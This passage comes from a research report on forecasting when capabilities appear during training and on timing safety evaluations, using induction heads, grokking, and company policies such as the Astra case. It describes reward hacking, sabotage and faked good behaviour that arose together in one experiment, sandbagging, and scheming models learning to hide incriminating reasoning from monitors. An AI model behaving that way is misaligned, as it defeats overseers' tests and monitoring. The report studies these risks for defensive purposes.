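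This kind of repetition gives only a temporary early advantage, and it slows learning in the long run. In more realistic models, too much repetition can also lead to overfitting.

### From the toy model to real transformers

When Zucchet and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on a version of this task, the loss still dropped suddenly after a plateau. Power laws still fitted the length of the wait, but with different exponents. The table shows how much longer the wait becomes when T or d doubles. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, adapts the update size for each parameter, while plain gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for all of them.

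| Set-up | Effect of doubling T | Effect of doubling d |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, ignoring the logarithm | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| One-layer transformer, SGD | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |

On the hardest versions of the task, Adam was almost 100 times faster than SGD. Doubling the sequence length increased the wait before the capability appeared by about 49% when the relevant token's position varied, but by only about 23% when the token was always in the same place. Network size mattered less. Doubling the number of layers increased the wait by about 4%, and doubling the number of attention heads increased it by about 12%.

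The theory explains why the onset should follow a power law and which settings should affect it, but it can't predict when the onset will occur in a real run. For that, researchers have to measure the exponents and the constant in runs where the onset has already happened. This took little compute for induction heads, which form early and in tiny models. Aoyama and colleagues' main set of runs took about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in total, 0.2% of the compute for one full run of the largest Pythia model they used. For a skill that appears only late in the largest runs, every example takes a lot of compute.

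### Whether longer contexts help or hurt

Zucchet and colleagues also studied associative recall, a task that models usually solve with an induction head. The model sees a list of pairs, such as "Y I, A X, U R", followed by the first letter of one pair, and has to give the second. The training time before the model learned the task grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made that time almost five times as long.

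In Muşat and colleagues' minimal transformer, three parts must form in a fixed order. The output layer first learns to copy whatever the second attention layer retrieves, which takes time proportional to the number of pairs, N. The second layer then learns to match the query to the right pair. This takes time proportional to N², because the untrained first layer passes on only about 1/N of the information required for the match, and the second layer's attention is still spread over the whole list. The first layer is the last to sharpen, and it does so quickly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) similarly attributes the sudden jump to three interacting parts of the circuit.

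These results seem to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, who found that the capability appears after fewer training steps when the context is longer. A longer context adds distractors, which makes the right token harder to find. In ordinary text, it also puts more tokens into each update and gives the model more repeated pairs to learn from. The recall task isolates the difficulty of finding the token, while in ordinary text the benefits seem to outweigh it, at least up to a context of about 2,000 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but haven't tested it. If it is right, even the direction of the effect depends on the data, so a law found on an artificial task can't be assumed to hold for a language model.

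Repetition also sped up the onset in the recall task, by up to four times within a list and two times across lists. With too much repetition, models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value, and did worse on lists without repetition.

### Laws for other skills

Models show a similar delay before learning facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other details. They tested the models on new sentences about the same people, so memorising the wording did not help. The models quickly learned which answers were common overall, then made no progress for a long time before starting to learn facts about individuals.

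The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. It depended more on the data than on model size, which ranged from 44 million to 400 million parameters. If larger models are usually trained for longer, some abilities that seem to emerge with size may instead appear because the longer training gets past such a plateau.

During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name when predicting a detail. To test whether this caused the plateau, the researchers trained a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model did not plateau.

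Mentioning some people much more often than others also made the capability appear sooner. The best results came from making a person's frequency proportional to 1/rank^a, with a between 0.6 and 0.8, where the most common person has rank 1. Training on a small group first and adding everyone else later left the model with even more knowledge at the end. A forecast based only on the number of people would therefore be wrong if the developer changed how often each person appeared, or in what order.

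For most other skills, researchers have found only parts of a timing law. Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work in which batch size had a similar effect on when models develop attention patterns that follow grammar. "Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" found that function-vector heads, which represent the task shown by a few examples, appear at around step 16,000 in all seven Pythia models, about 16 times as many steps into training as induction heads. Unlike induction heads, they strengthen gradually until the end of training. All seven models used the same batch size and context length, so we can't tell from them how the timing would change with different settings.

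## Watching a training run for signs that a capability is about to appear

The timing law for induction heads gives the same forecast for every run with the same batch size and context length, but runs that differ only in their seed form them at different steps. To predict these differences, a forecaster has to examine the model's internals during training and look for a precursor, which is an internal component or measurement that changes before the capability appears.

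### Progress that the loss curve doesn't show

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to tell whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s in certain positions. The network has to learn which positions matter. With 50 positions, three of which matter, there are 19,600 possible combinations, and a guess with two of the three right does no better than chance. The error stays near 50% for a long time and then suddenly falls to zero.

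Each update slightly strengthened the weights on the right bits, and the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the error was flat. The network wasn't simply guessing until it got lucky, because random guessing would sometimes succeed almost at once, and no network did in a million trials. Barak and colleagues defined a progress measure as a quantity calculated from the network's weights that predicts when the network will succeed. They showed that such quantities grow during the plateau, but didn't use one to make a forecast. They also found that the time to success depended much more on the starting weights than on the order of the data.

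Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found similar hidden progress in grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out its method. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for five values of k. It then scores each possible answer c with a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

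The sum is largest at the right answer, where every cosine equals 1.

Nanda and colleagues built two measures from these five frequencies, the loss after removing all frequencies except these five from the network and the loss after removing only these five. Both changed smoothly before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training examples, then built the general method, and finally lost the memorised answers because of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights at every step. Test accuracy jumped during this last phase, after the general method had formed. But they found the five frequencies by analysing the trained network, so they detected these earlier changes only after the fact.

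In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) forecast only whether a network would grok, not when. They noticed that the training loss oscillates early in runs that later generalise. Across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, the strength of the oscillations in the first 400 steps varied in a similar way to test accuracy at step 10,000. In one run, the network had memorised its examples by step 300 but generalised only at about step 7,000, so a correct forecast at step 400 would have had a lead factor of about 17.

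They also had to decide when to count a run as a failure, since it might still generalise later. They fitted a curve for the usual time to generalise given the amount of training data, and waited 1,000 steps beyond that time.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the local learning coefficient, which reflects how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. They used changes in the coefficient to divide training into stages, most of which matched changes in the network's structure and behaviour. They identified the stages from the completed curve, so they also detected changes rather than forecasting them.

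### Why coming first isn't enough

A signal can come before a jump in every run and still be useless for forecasting it. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, tested a signal based on how many of a network's hidden units had organised around the same pattern. Memorisation came before generalisation in all 179 runs that grokked, and on average it came earlier than the hidden-unit signal. But every run on a given task memorised its examples at the same checkpoint, so the timing of memorisation couldn't predict which run would generalise first.

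The signal was hardly better, as its timing had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the time of generalisation. In eight of the nine tasks, the delay between the signal and generalisation varied more than the time of generalisation itself, so adding the average delay to the time of the signal would have given a worse forecast than guessing the average time of generalisation. Sivasankar withdrew an earlier version of the paper, which had described a related signal as a causal precursor and an early predictor.

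### Forecasting the induction head

Howe scored a precursor, the previous-token head that induction depends on, as a forecast of when a model would learn to copy repeated text. The scoring covered lead times, intervals and false alarms.

The 30 two-layer transformers learned an artificial language in which each token makes certain next tokens more likely. Passages also repeated earlier stretches of tokens at varying distances. The distances had to vary because models trained on Howe's first design could copy by looking back a fixed number of positions, without an induction head.

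The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. Onset came when the model's copy advantage, the improvement in its predictions on repeated text, reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row.

In these runs, the internal component gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the time to onset, with a range of 825 to 1,125 steps. The loss threshold that ranked the runs equally well gave far less warning, and in the worst case the loss crossed it 25 steps after onset. Copying also improved slightly before the jump, but the timing of this improvement had no relationship with onset (a correlation of −0.03), so it didn't help predict when the jump would happen.

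Howe then used 15 of the 30 runs to predict that the onset would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The onset fell within that interval in all of the other 15 runs. The interval spans 300 steps, while the onsets of the 30 runs were spread over 1,750, so the alarm removed most of the uncertainty about when a particular run would learn to copy.

Two further tests used new settings. Howe published the rule before training the new models and scored it once.

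| Test | Onset inside the interval | Rank correlation | Median lead (steps) | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 15 of 15 | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0.952 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

The correlation and lead in the first row are for all 30 runs. The interval was meant to contain the onset 90% of the time, and these results are consistent with that, but the samples are small. Even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

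### Runs in which the capability can't form

The last column of the table comes from negative runs that Howe built on purpose. Ten of the first 15 used the same language without any repetition, so the models had nothing to copy. The other five used one-layer models, which can't form an induction head.

No previous-token heads appeared in the ten runs without repetition, where the highest score was 0.061. Howe had expected them to appear there and set off false alarms. In this language, a model needs only the current token to predict the next one, unless the text repeats. Attending to the previous token is therefore useful only for copying, which made the previous-token head an unusually specific signal.

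In real text, however, the previous token often helps predict the next one. Howe therefore built a second language, in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one. Howe again blocked ten runs from learning to copy, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. The previous-token head had formed because it was useful for something other than copying, so a forecaster relying on the alarm would have wrongly predicted that copying would appear.

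The new alarm required both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation. It never went off in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did learn to copy, the alarms came in the same order as the onsets of copying, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Used alone, the improvement in copying triggered an alarm too early in two of those ten runs.

This test favored the combined alarm. A model that can't learn to copy is unlikely to improve at copying even slightly, so half of the alarm was almost certain to stay off. A harder test would use runs in which copying starts to improve and then stalls.

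The combined alarm raised no false alarms in the 33 blocked runs across all the experiments, in either kind of language. With only 33 runs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. That figure also assumes that the blocked runs resemble the failures a developer would meet in practice.

### A fixed delay or a fixed proportion

The interval of 825 to 1,125 steps worked in the first tests because the changes to the model and language hardly affected the speed of learning. Howe found that halving the learning rate made the delay between alarm and onset 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A typical delay was then about 2,200 or 2,300 steps, far outside the interval.

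The ratio of onset time to alarm time was much more stable. In 80 runs, covering both kinds of language and all the changes in settings, onset came at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, with a median of 1.19.

Suppose that the alarm goes off at step 5,000:

| Rule | Calculation | Central forecast | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 5,000 + 825 to 5,000 + 1,125 | 5,975 | 5,825 to 6,125 | 300 |
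| Proportional | 5,000 × 1.11 to 5,000 × 1.36 | 5,950 | 5,550 to 6,800 | 1,250 |

The two rules give almost the same central forecast, but the proportional rule's interval is about four times as wide. If the settings match those of the original 30 runs, the fixed rule is better. The proportional rule adds little in that case, because those runs already show that onset usually comes between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

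The proportional rule is useful when the settings have changed and the old onset times no longer apply. Suppose a run with half the learning rate sets off the alarm at step 12,000. The fixed rule gives an onset between steps 12,825 and 13,125, while the proportional rule gives one between steps 13,320 and 16,320. The typical delay of 2,200 steps would put onset at about step 14,200, which is within the proportional rule's interval but about 1,000 steps after the fixed rule's interval ends.

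Howe noticed the constant ratio only after seeing the results, so it needed to be tested on new runs. In all five new runs, which used a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used, the onset fell within the proportional interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step. This is encouraging, but five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

Nobody knows why the ratio is so stable. Howe suggests that patterns in the data compete for influence over each update, which delays onset and lengthens the warning period in proportion. This is still a hypothesis, and the ratio could differ for other architectures or capabilities.

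### Grokking monitors that stopped working

Howe had first tried to build monitors for grokking, using 466 training runs on arithmetic and on recognising handwritten digits. Interventions in some runs changed the time to generalise by up to a factor of 100.

On digit recognition, a monitor that combined several signals predicted generalisation a median of 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the delay before generalisation. It raised no false alarms in the runs that had learned the wrong structure. One of its main inputs was the weight norm, the overall size of the network's weights, which usually shrinks as a network approaches generalisation.

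The monitor failed when the training recipe changed. Some interventions held the weight norm at a level where ordinary runs never generalise, but these runs still generalised. An alarm based on the norm alone then gave a median of zero steps' notice, and the combined monitor did almost as badly. It had learned to avoid false alarms by not firing at such norms, so it did not fire while these networks generalised.

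A simpler monitor, which looked only for the structure the network needed, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps' notice after the recipe changed. But it was more likely to raise false alarms in runs that had part of the right structure and never generalised. The best compromise combined the structure signal with a range of weight norms in which generalisation was known to be possible. Howe took this range from earlier experiments instead of fitting it to the monitor's training runs. The combined monitor still gave a median of 12,400 steps' notice after the recipe changed.

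Two other attempts failed completely. On arithmetic, some blocked runs showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before generalising, and no monitor could keep false alarms at or below 5%. Another monitor, which needed no knowledge of the task, mostly detected which runs had received an intervention. It had seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but when Howe retested it, it set off false alarms in new negative runs.

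The last failure is a reason to be cautious about other general-purpose signals. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) measures how strongly a few directions of change dominate the last ten or so updates to a network's weights. A shift in this pattern came before generalisation in all 24 runs with weight decay, but in only one of 24 without it. Because the two groups differed in weight decay, the comparison can't show whether the shift is a sign of approaching generalisation or just an effect of that setting. Testing the signal on runs that have weight decay but never generalise would help to distinguish these explanations.

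*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a related signal, a sharp rise in the curvature of the loss around the network's path. In earlier arithmetic experiments, the rise started 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Blocking the updates that moved the network off its main path prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature didn't speed it up. So curvature may accompany grokking without controlling when it happens.

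### Evidence from larger models

The order Howe found also appears in public language models. In the Pythia models, the previous-token head was already forming at 1.07 billion tokens, when the copy advantage was only 0.02 nats. By the next public checkpoint, about a billion tokens later, it had risen to 9.7 nats.

Two generations of models from the Allen Institute for AI showed the same order. In the original OLMo, the previous-token head was present at 8 billion tokens, but copying didn't pass the 2-nat criterion until 12 billion, much later than in Pythia. In OLMo-2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens but copying was not. The model could copy by 21 billion, the next checkpoint Howe tested.

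These models confirm the order, but they can't be used to test the forecast because their checkpoints are too far apart to measure the delay and each set of models has only one run at each size. The checkpoints of the Pythia models trained with ten seeds are just as far apart when induction heads form, but those models could still be used to test precursors of skills that appear later and at more varied times.

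Howe also found that the smallest Pythia model partly lost its induction heads. Their score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens. Forecasting when a capability will appear therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor for harmful behaviour that works on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, though it usually detects a change as it happens. For each of seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they found a direction in the model's internal activity by comparing prompts that encouraged the trait with prompts that discouraged it. Every ten steps of finetuning, the monitor measures how far the model's activity has moved along each direction and estimates how often the model would give harmful answers.

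All five of its false alarms at individual checkpoints came in runs that did become harmful later, so they were really early warnings. But the calibration often failed to carry over:

| Change from the original set-up | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| New finetuning data, same models | 1.8% |
| Finetuning all the weights instead of a small added set | About 22% |
| A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | 100% |
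| The same Qwen model, after recalibration on its own runs | 16.4% |

Calibration transferred well to Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. The monitor also couldn't reliably detect harmful behaviour when finetuning started from an already misaligned model, even after recalibration. Like Howe's grokking monitors, it may need recalibration after a seemingly minor change to the training recipe.

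A developer can also ask a language model to forecast the rest of a run from its record so far. In one example, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the first 20% of a pretraining run and the run's settings. The model's forecasts of eight later measurements had an average error of 0.045, compared with 1.24 for assuming that the last value would not change. With only the curve, the model's error was 0.58. The settings helped, but this was a trend forecast for a single run of a one-layer model.

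### Applying the method to a new capability

Howe's procedure could be used for any capability with a known precursor:

1. Define onset with a fixed score, and find an internal component that forms before the capability.
2. Combine a measure of that component with a measure of slight improvement in the capability itself.
3. Record both often enough to see the delay between alarm and onset.
4. Train negative runs in which the capability can't form, including some in which the component is useful for another purpose.
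5. Train many small models with different seeds, and measure the ratio of onset step to alarm step.
6. Fix the rule in advance and test it on new runs with different settings.
7. Check the calibration again after any change that could affect the speed of learning.

All of these steps ran on a single consumer graphics card for induction heads in tiny models, but each is much harder with a frontier model.

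The first obstacle is that researchers don't know the precursors of most capabilities, including the dangerous ones. They discovered the role of previous-token heads by studying models that already had induction heads, which isn't possible for a capability that no model has yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that internal changes and changes in behaviour can happen at different times and speeds. Some capabilities may have a gradual precursor that gives plenty of warning, while others may have none.

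Even a known precursor is easy to miss with the wrong measurement. Sivasankar's networks learned multiplication modulo a prime number. The pattern in their hidden units becomes visible when the possible answers are listed as successive powers of a suitable number, which turns multiplication into addition of the exponents. With the prime 97, this ordering revealed the pattern before generalisation in 17 of 20 networks, while the ordinary order (1, 2, 3 and so on) revealed it in only one, even though both analyses used the same network activity.

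A developer with only one run at the largest size also can't measure how the delay varies between seeds. They have to calibrate on smaller runs, and Howe's models were far too small to show whether the ratio of 1.19 holds at the largest size.

Some evidence suggests that timing can carry over between model sizes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts when reward hacking will begin in models learning to program through reinforcement learning. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in its tests instead of solving the problem. The paper defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. Unlike Howe's method, this one makes its forecast before the run starts.

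SimHack is a small simulator of training. For each programming problem, it stores the probability that the model will answer correctly, hack the test or do something else. At each simulated step, it draws some attempts and updates the probabilities for every problem. It fits the size of these updates to real runs, including how much a successful hack on one problem raises the probability of hacks on others.

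Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for eight training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. Their predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation across recipes was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict another five gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varied so much between runs. How often a model hacked before training was a poor guide to onset, since some models that rarely hacked at first reached onset sooner than others that had hacked more often.

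This forecast worked across a roughly sevenfold difference in size, but under favourable conditions. Both models trained on the same set of problems, the researchers already knew the flaws in the tests, and the small models had learned to exploit them. If a capability appeared only in the larger model, the small models would have no onset to fit the forecast to. Deng and colleagues also treated runs without an onset as if onset had come at the last step, so the error figure doesn't show how well the simulator separates late onsets from runs where hacking never takes over.

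Negative runs may be the hardest part to reproduce at scale. Copying depends on repeated text, which is simple to remove, but it isn't clear which data to remove for a skill like planning a cyberattack, and removing too much would change the model in many other ways. Each full-size negative run would also cost about as much as the original, so the false-alarm rate would have to be estimated from smaller models too.

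The training setup often changes during a large run, and none of Howe's tests covered this. If the learning rate or data mixture changed between the alarm and onset, steps before and after the change would no longer be comparable. A forecaster who knows the planned schedule might be able to correct for a change in learning rate by adding up the learning rate at each step instead of counting steps, but this would need its own test.

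## Timing safety evaluations with these forecasts

Even with a reliable warning of a dangerous capability, an evaluator would have to decide how to respond. Thorough tests take days or weeks, and new safeguards usually take longer to build, so a forecast is useful only if it arrives early enough for the decision that depends on it.

| Decision | When | What could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests and safeguards to build | Before the run | A scale forecast from smaller or existing models |
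| Which checkpoints to test | Before the run, with updates during it | A loss threshold converted into a step, or a timing law |
| Whether to stop and look now | During the run | A precursor alarm, or a score that departs from its trend |
| Whether staff may use the model | Before internal use | Direct tests, and a forecast of what further training will add |
| Whether the public may use it | Before release | Direct tests, and an estimate of later gains from better tools |

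A rough forecast is good enough for the first decision, which is whether to start work on safeguards. If there is a 20% chance that the next model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer already has reason to start, and the safeguards will still be useful if the capability arrives one model later.

An alarm can be a good reason to test a checkpoint but a weak reason to stop the run, because most runs may never develop the capability, and many alarms could therefore be false. Suppose one run in ten develops it, and the alarm goes off in 90% of those runs and 5% of the others. In 1,000 runs, there would be 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so a third of the alarms would be false. If the false-alarm rate were 9%, which Howe's 33 blocked runs are too few to rule out, nearly half would be false.

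Tests for some dangers can wait until the training run is over. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the large AI developers, points out that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to a model, so developers can test for it close to release. Models could cause harm during development if they act autonomously, deceive their testers, or are worth stealing for a sophisticated attacker, so those capabilities need earlier tests.

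### What the frameworks require

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, so a run with three times the compute and methods three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase.

Anthropic changed this rule and later dropped it, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, it kept the fourfold compute interval but replaced the three months with six months of accumulated post-training improvements, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the version in force from July 2026 has no interval based on compute.

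Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model. These triggers depend on people using the model. Anthropic may well test checkpoints of a model that nobody uses yet, but its policy sets no required schedule for those tests.

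The consequences of a late warning have also changed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has developed, or will "imminently" develop, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Applying that rule requires forecasting the capabilities of both Anthropic's models and its competitors', but the policy gives no method for either forecast.

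Forecasts have a more explicit place in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development. Forecasts matter at three points:

- If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will choose a checkpoint during development and test it under the framework.
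- If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards before it has formally decided that the model has crossed it.
- A model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical needs extra safety and security controls during development.

The framework doesn't specify how to make these forecasts, how accurate they must be or how far apart the tests can be. OpenAI has since added checks at fixed stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external use.

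METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that nine of the twelve published company policies address how often to test. One of the nine is version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The company sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier their models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify it. During development, they must run lighter tests at trigger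 points that they can define by measures such as time or training compute. The required date estimate is similar to the forecasts in earlier sections, but the code sets no standard of accuracy.

OpenAI has also proposed tying safety requirements to the training loss. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, suggests basing capability thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold.

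Developers can predict perplexity well before a run starts. For example, a perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.303 nats, which the one-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would reach at about step 160,000. But a model's capabilities at a given loss depend on its training data and can grow in post-training. A perplexity threshold would therefore be a good way to schedule tests, but a poor substitute for them.

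### The Astra case

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It reported this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a model meets the Critical threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

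OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could trigger a security review. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

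The August announcement mentions no advance forecast. It also gives a date but no training step or amount of compute, so outsiders can't calculate a lead factor. OpenAI may have had private warnings, but it had to stop some work until its controls were adequate, which suggests that it wasn't fully prepared. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Yet Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was still rewriting it.

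OpenAI had given earlier notice for biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it set out the safeguards and tests it was preparing.

Anthropic researchers dated a change in behaviour more precisely in an experiment published in 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage safety work and to fake good behaviour, although nobody had trained it to do either.

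The cheating was a useful sign that other behaviours had changed, but it gave little or no advance warning because they rose at about the same time as the cheating. A forecast of when cheating would begin, like those from the SimHack simulator, could have given more warning. A developer could also use such a forecast to schedule tests for sabotage, if cheating and sabotage rise together in other models too.

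### How far apart the tests can be

Under Anthropic's old fourfold interval, the last interval covers the final 75% of a training run if every step uses the same compute. In a 100-day run, the tests would fall on about days 2, 6, 25 and 100. If the last model tested had a quarter of the new model's effective compute, the rule wouldn't require a test until the end of the run, unless the time limit came first.

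Some forecasts need a round of finetuning, so suppose that evaluators make them only when they test. Let λ be the forecast's lead factor, r the ratio between the compute at one test and the next, and T the day of onset. The forecast becomes possible on day T/λ, but the next test might not come until day rT/λ. At a steady pace, the shortest possible notice is therefore

notice = T × (1 − r/λ)

If r is larger than λ, there may be no notice at all. The finetuning forecast for CommonsenseQA had a lead factor of 1.9. For an onset on day 60, such a forecast becomes possible on day 32, and both days fall between the tests on day 25 and day 100. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fourfold interval, on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a test comes in time is

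ln 1.9/ln 4 = 46%

More than half the time, the evaluators would discover the capability only after it had appeared.

They also need time to act on the forecast. If they need 14 days and the onset is on day 60, r can be at most λ × (1 − 14/60).

| Forecast | Lead factor | Notice with constant checking | Widest spacing that leaves 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning, MMLU | 4.3 | 46 days | 3.3 times |
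| Finetuning, CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 28 days | 1.46 times |
| Precursor alarm for copying | 1.19 | 10 days | None |

A lead factor of 1.19 can't give two weeks' notice of a capability that appears on day 60 of training, however often the evaluators check. It could for one that appears on day 100, because the lead is then 16 days. All three figures come from small models, and it isn't known whether they hold for frontier models.

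The safety margin in Anthropic's first policy fits the same formula. A model that passed its tests was supposed to be at least a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. With λ = 6 and r = 4, it would still be a factor of 1.5 below that level at the next test. A sixfold margin requires a longer lead than any of Snell and colleagues' finetuning forecasts achieved. Van Adrichem and colleagues got a far longer lead on school maths by using hints, but only with a teacher that could already do the task.

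Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer, because it couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

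A forecast of the onset step also lets evaluators concentrate their tests where the capability is most likely to appear. In the earlier example of a skill that appears at a loss of 2.30, the forecast range ran from step 110,000 to 270,000. If each test comes at 1.2 times the step of the previous one, six tests cover that range, at steps 110,000, 132,000, 158,000, 190,000, 228,000 and 274,000. Starting from step 10,000 with the same spacing would take 20 tests. Evaluators would still want a few tests outside the range, in case the forecast is wrong.

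### What full tests cost

The Frontier Model Forum gives typical times for two kinds of assessment. Comparing a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing whether a model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks when the model is near a threshold. That work can include manual tests, expert review and several attempts to draw out the model's best performance. Studies that simulate much of an attack need even more resources and may not be practical for every model.

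Complications can add to these times. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about Astra, although it may not have been testing the whole time. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their methods.

Finetuning may add little time to an evaluation. At the rate used in Snell and colleagues' experiments, each new checkpoint would need about 9 to 13 finetuning runs for MMLU, or 21 to 32 for CoLA. If each run took six hours and ten could run at once, finetuning would take at most half a day for MMLU or a day for CoLA. Finetuning a frontier model could take much longer, and someone would first have to write the training examples for each dangerous capability.

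The amount of compute needed is also manageable. Anthropic's first policy set aside 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities. If each test used 1% of the compute the run had used so far, testing each time that compute grew fourfold would add about 1.3% to the run's total. Testing at every 1.46-fold increase would add 3.2%, and at every 1.19-fold increase, 6.3%. For comparison, Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20%.

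The main constraint is therefore the experts' time. With tests a factor of 1.46 apart, a two-week assessment that began on day 10 would still be running when the next one was due on day 15. The assessments would stop overlapping only after about day 30.

Developers can get around this by running quick checks often and saving the full assessment for when something changes. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers tracking perplexity and benchmark scores throughout training, in a few cases on live dashboards. A larger jump than is usual between model generations can prompt a closer look. According to the report, nobody can yet reliably infer real-world capabilities from benchmark gains, so these indicators help developers choose which checkpoints to test but can't show that a model is safe.

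An unexpectedly low score is also worth investigating, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. A good scale forecast would make such a shortfall easier to notice, provided that the earlier models used to fit it were not also underperforming on purpose.

### Outside assessment of checkpoints

Developers decide which checkpoints to test and what to publish about them. Some evaluators want independent organisations to examine checkpoints, training data and the developer's record of what it changed during the run.

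The main worry is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. A model that is just starting to scheme would probably do it clumsily and write down its reasoning. Further training could then teach it to avoid behaviour that gets caught and to stop writing down incriminating reasoning. Developers could accidentally contribute to this if they train away each bad sign without fixing its cause. An earlier checkpoint might then contain evidence that the finished model doesn't. This is plausible but speculative, because nobody has yet found a competent schemer in a real training run.

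A developer in a hurry to release a model has little incentive to search for problems that customers won't notice, and outsiders can't check its assurances. Checkpoint tests can also run during training, so they don't have to delay the release the way tests of the final model often do.

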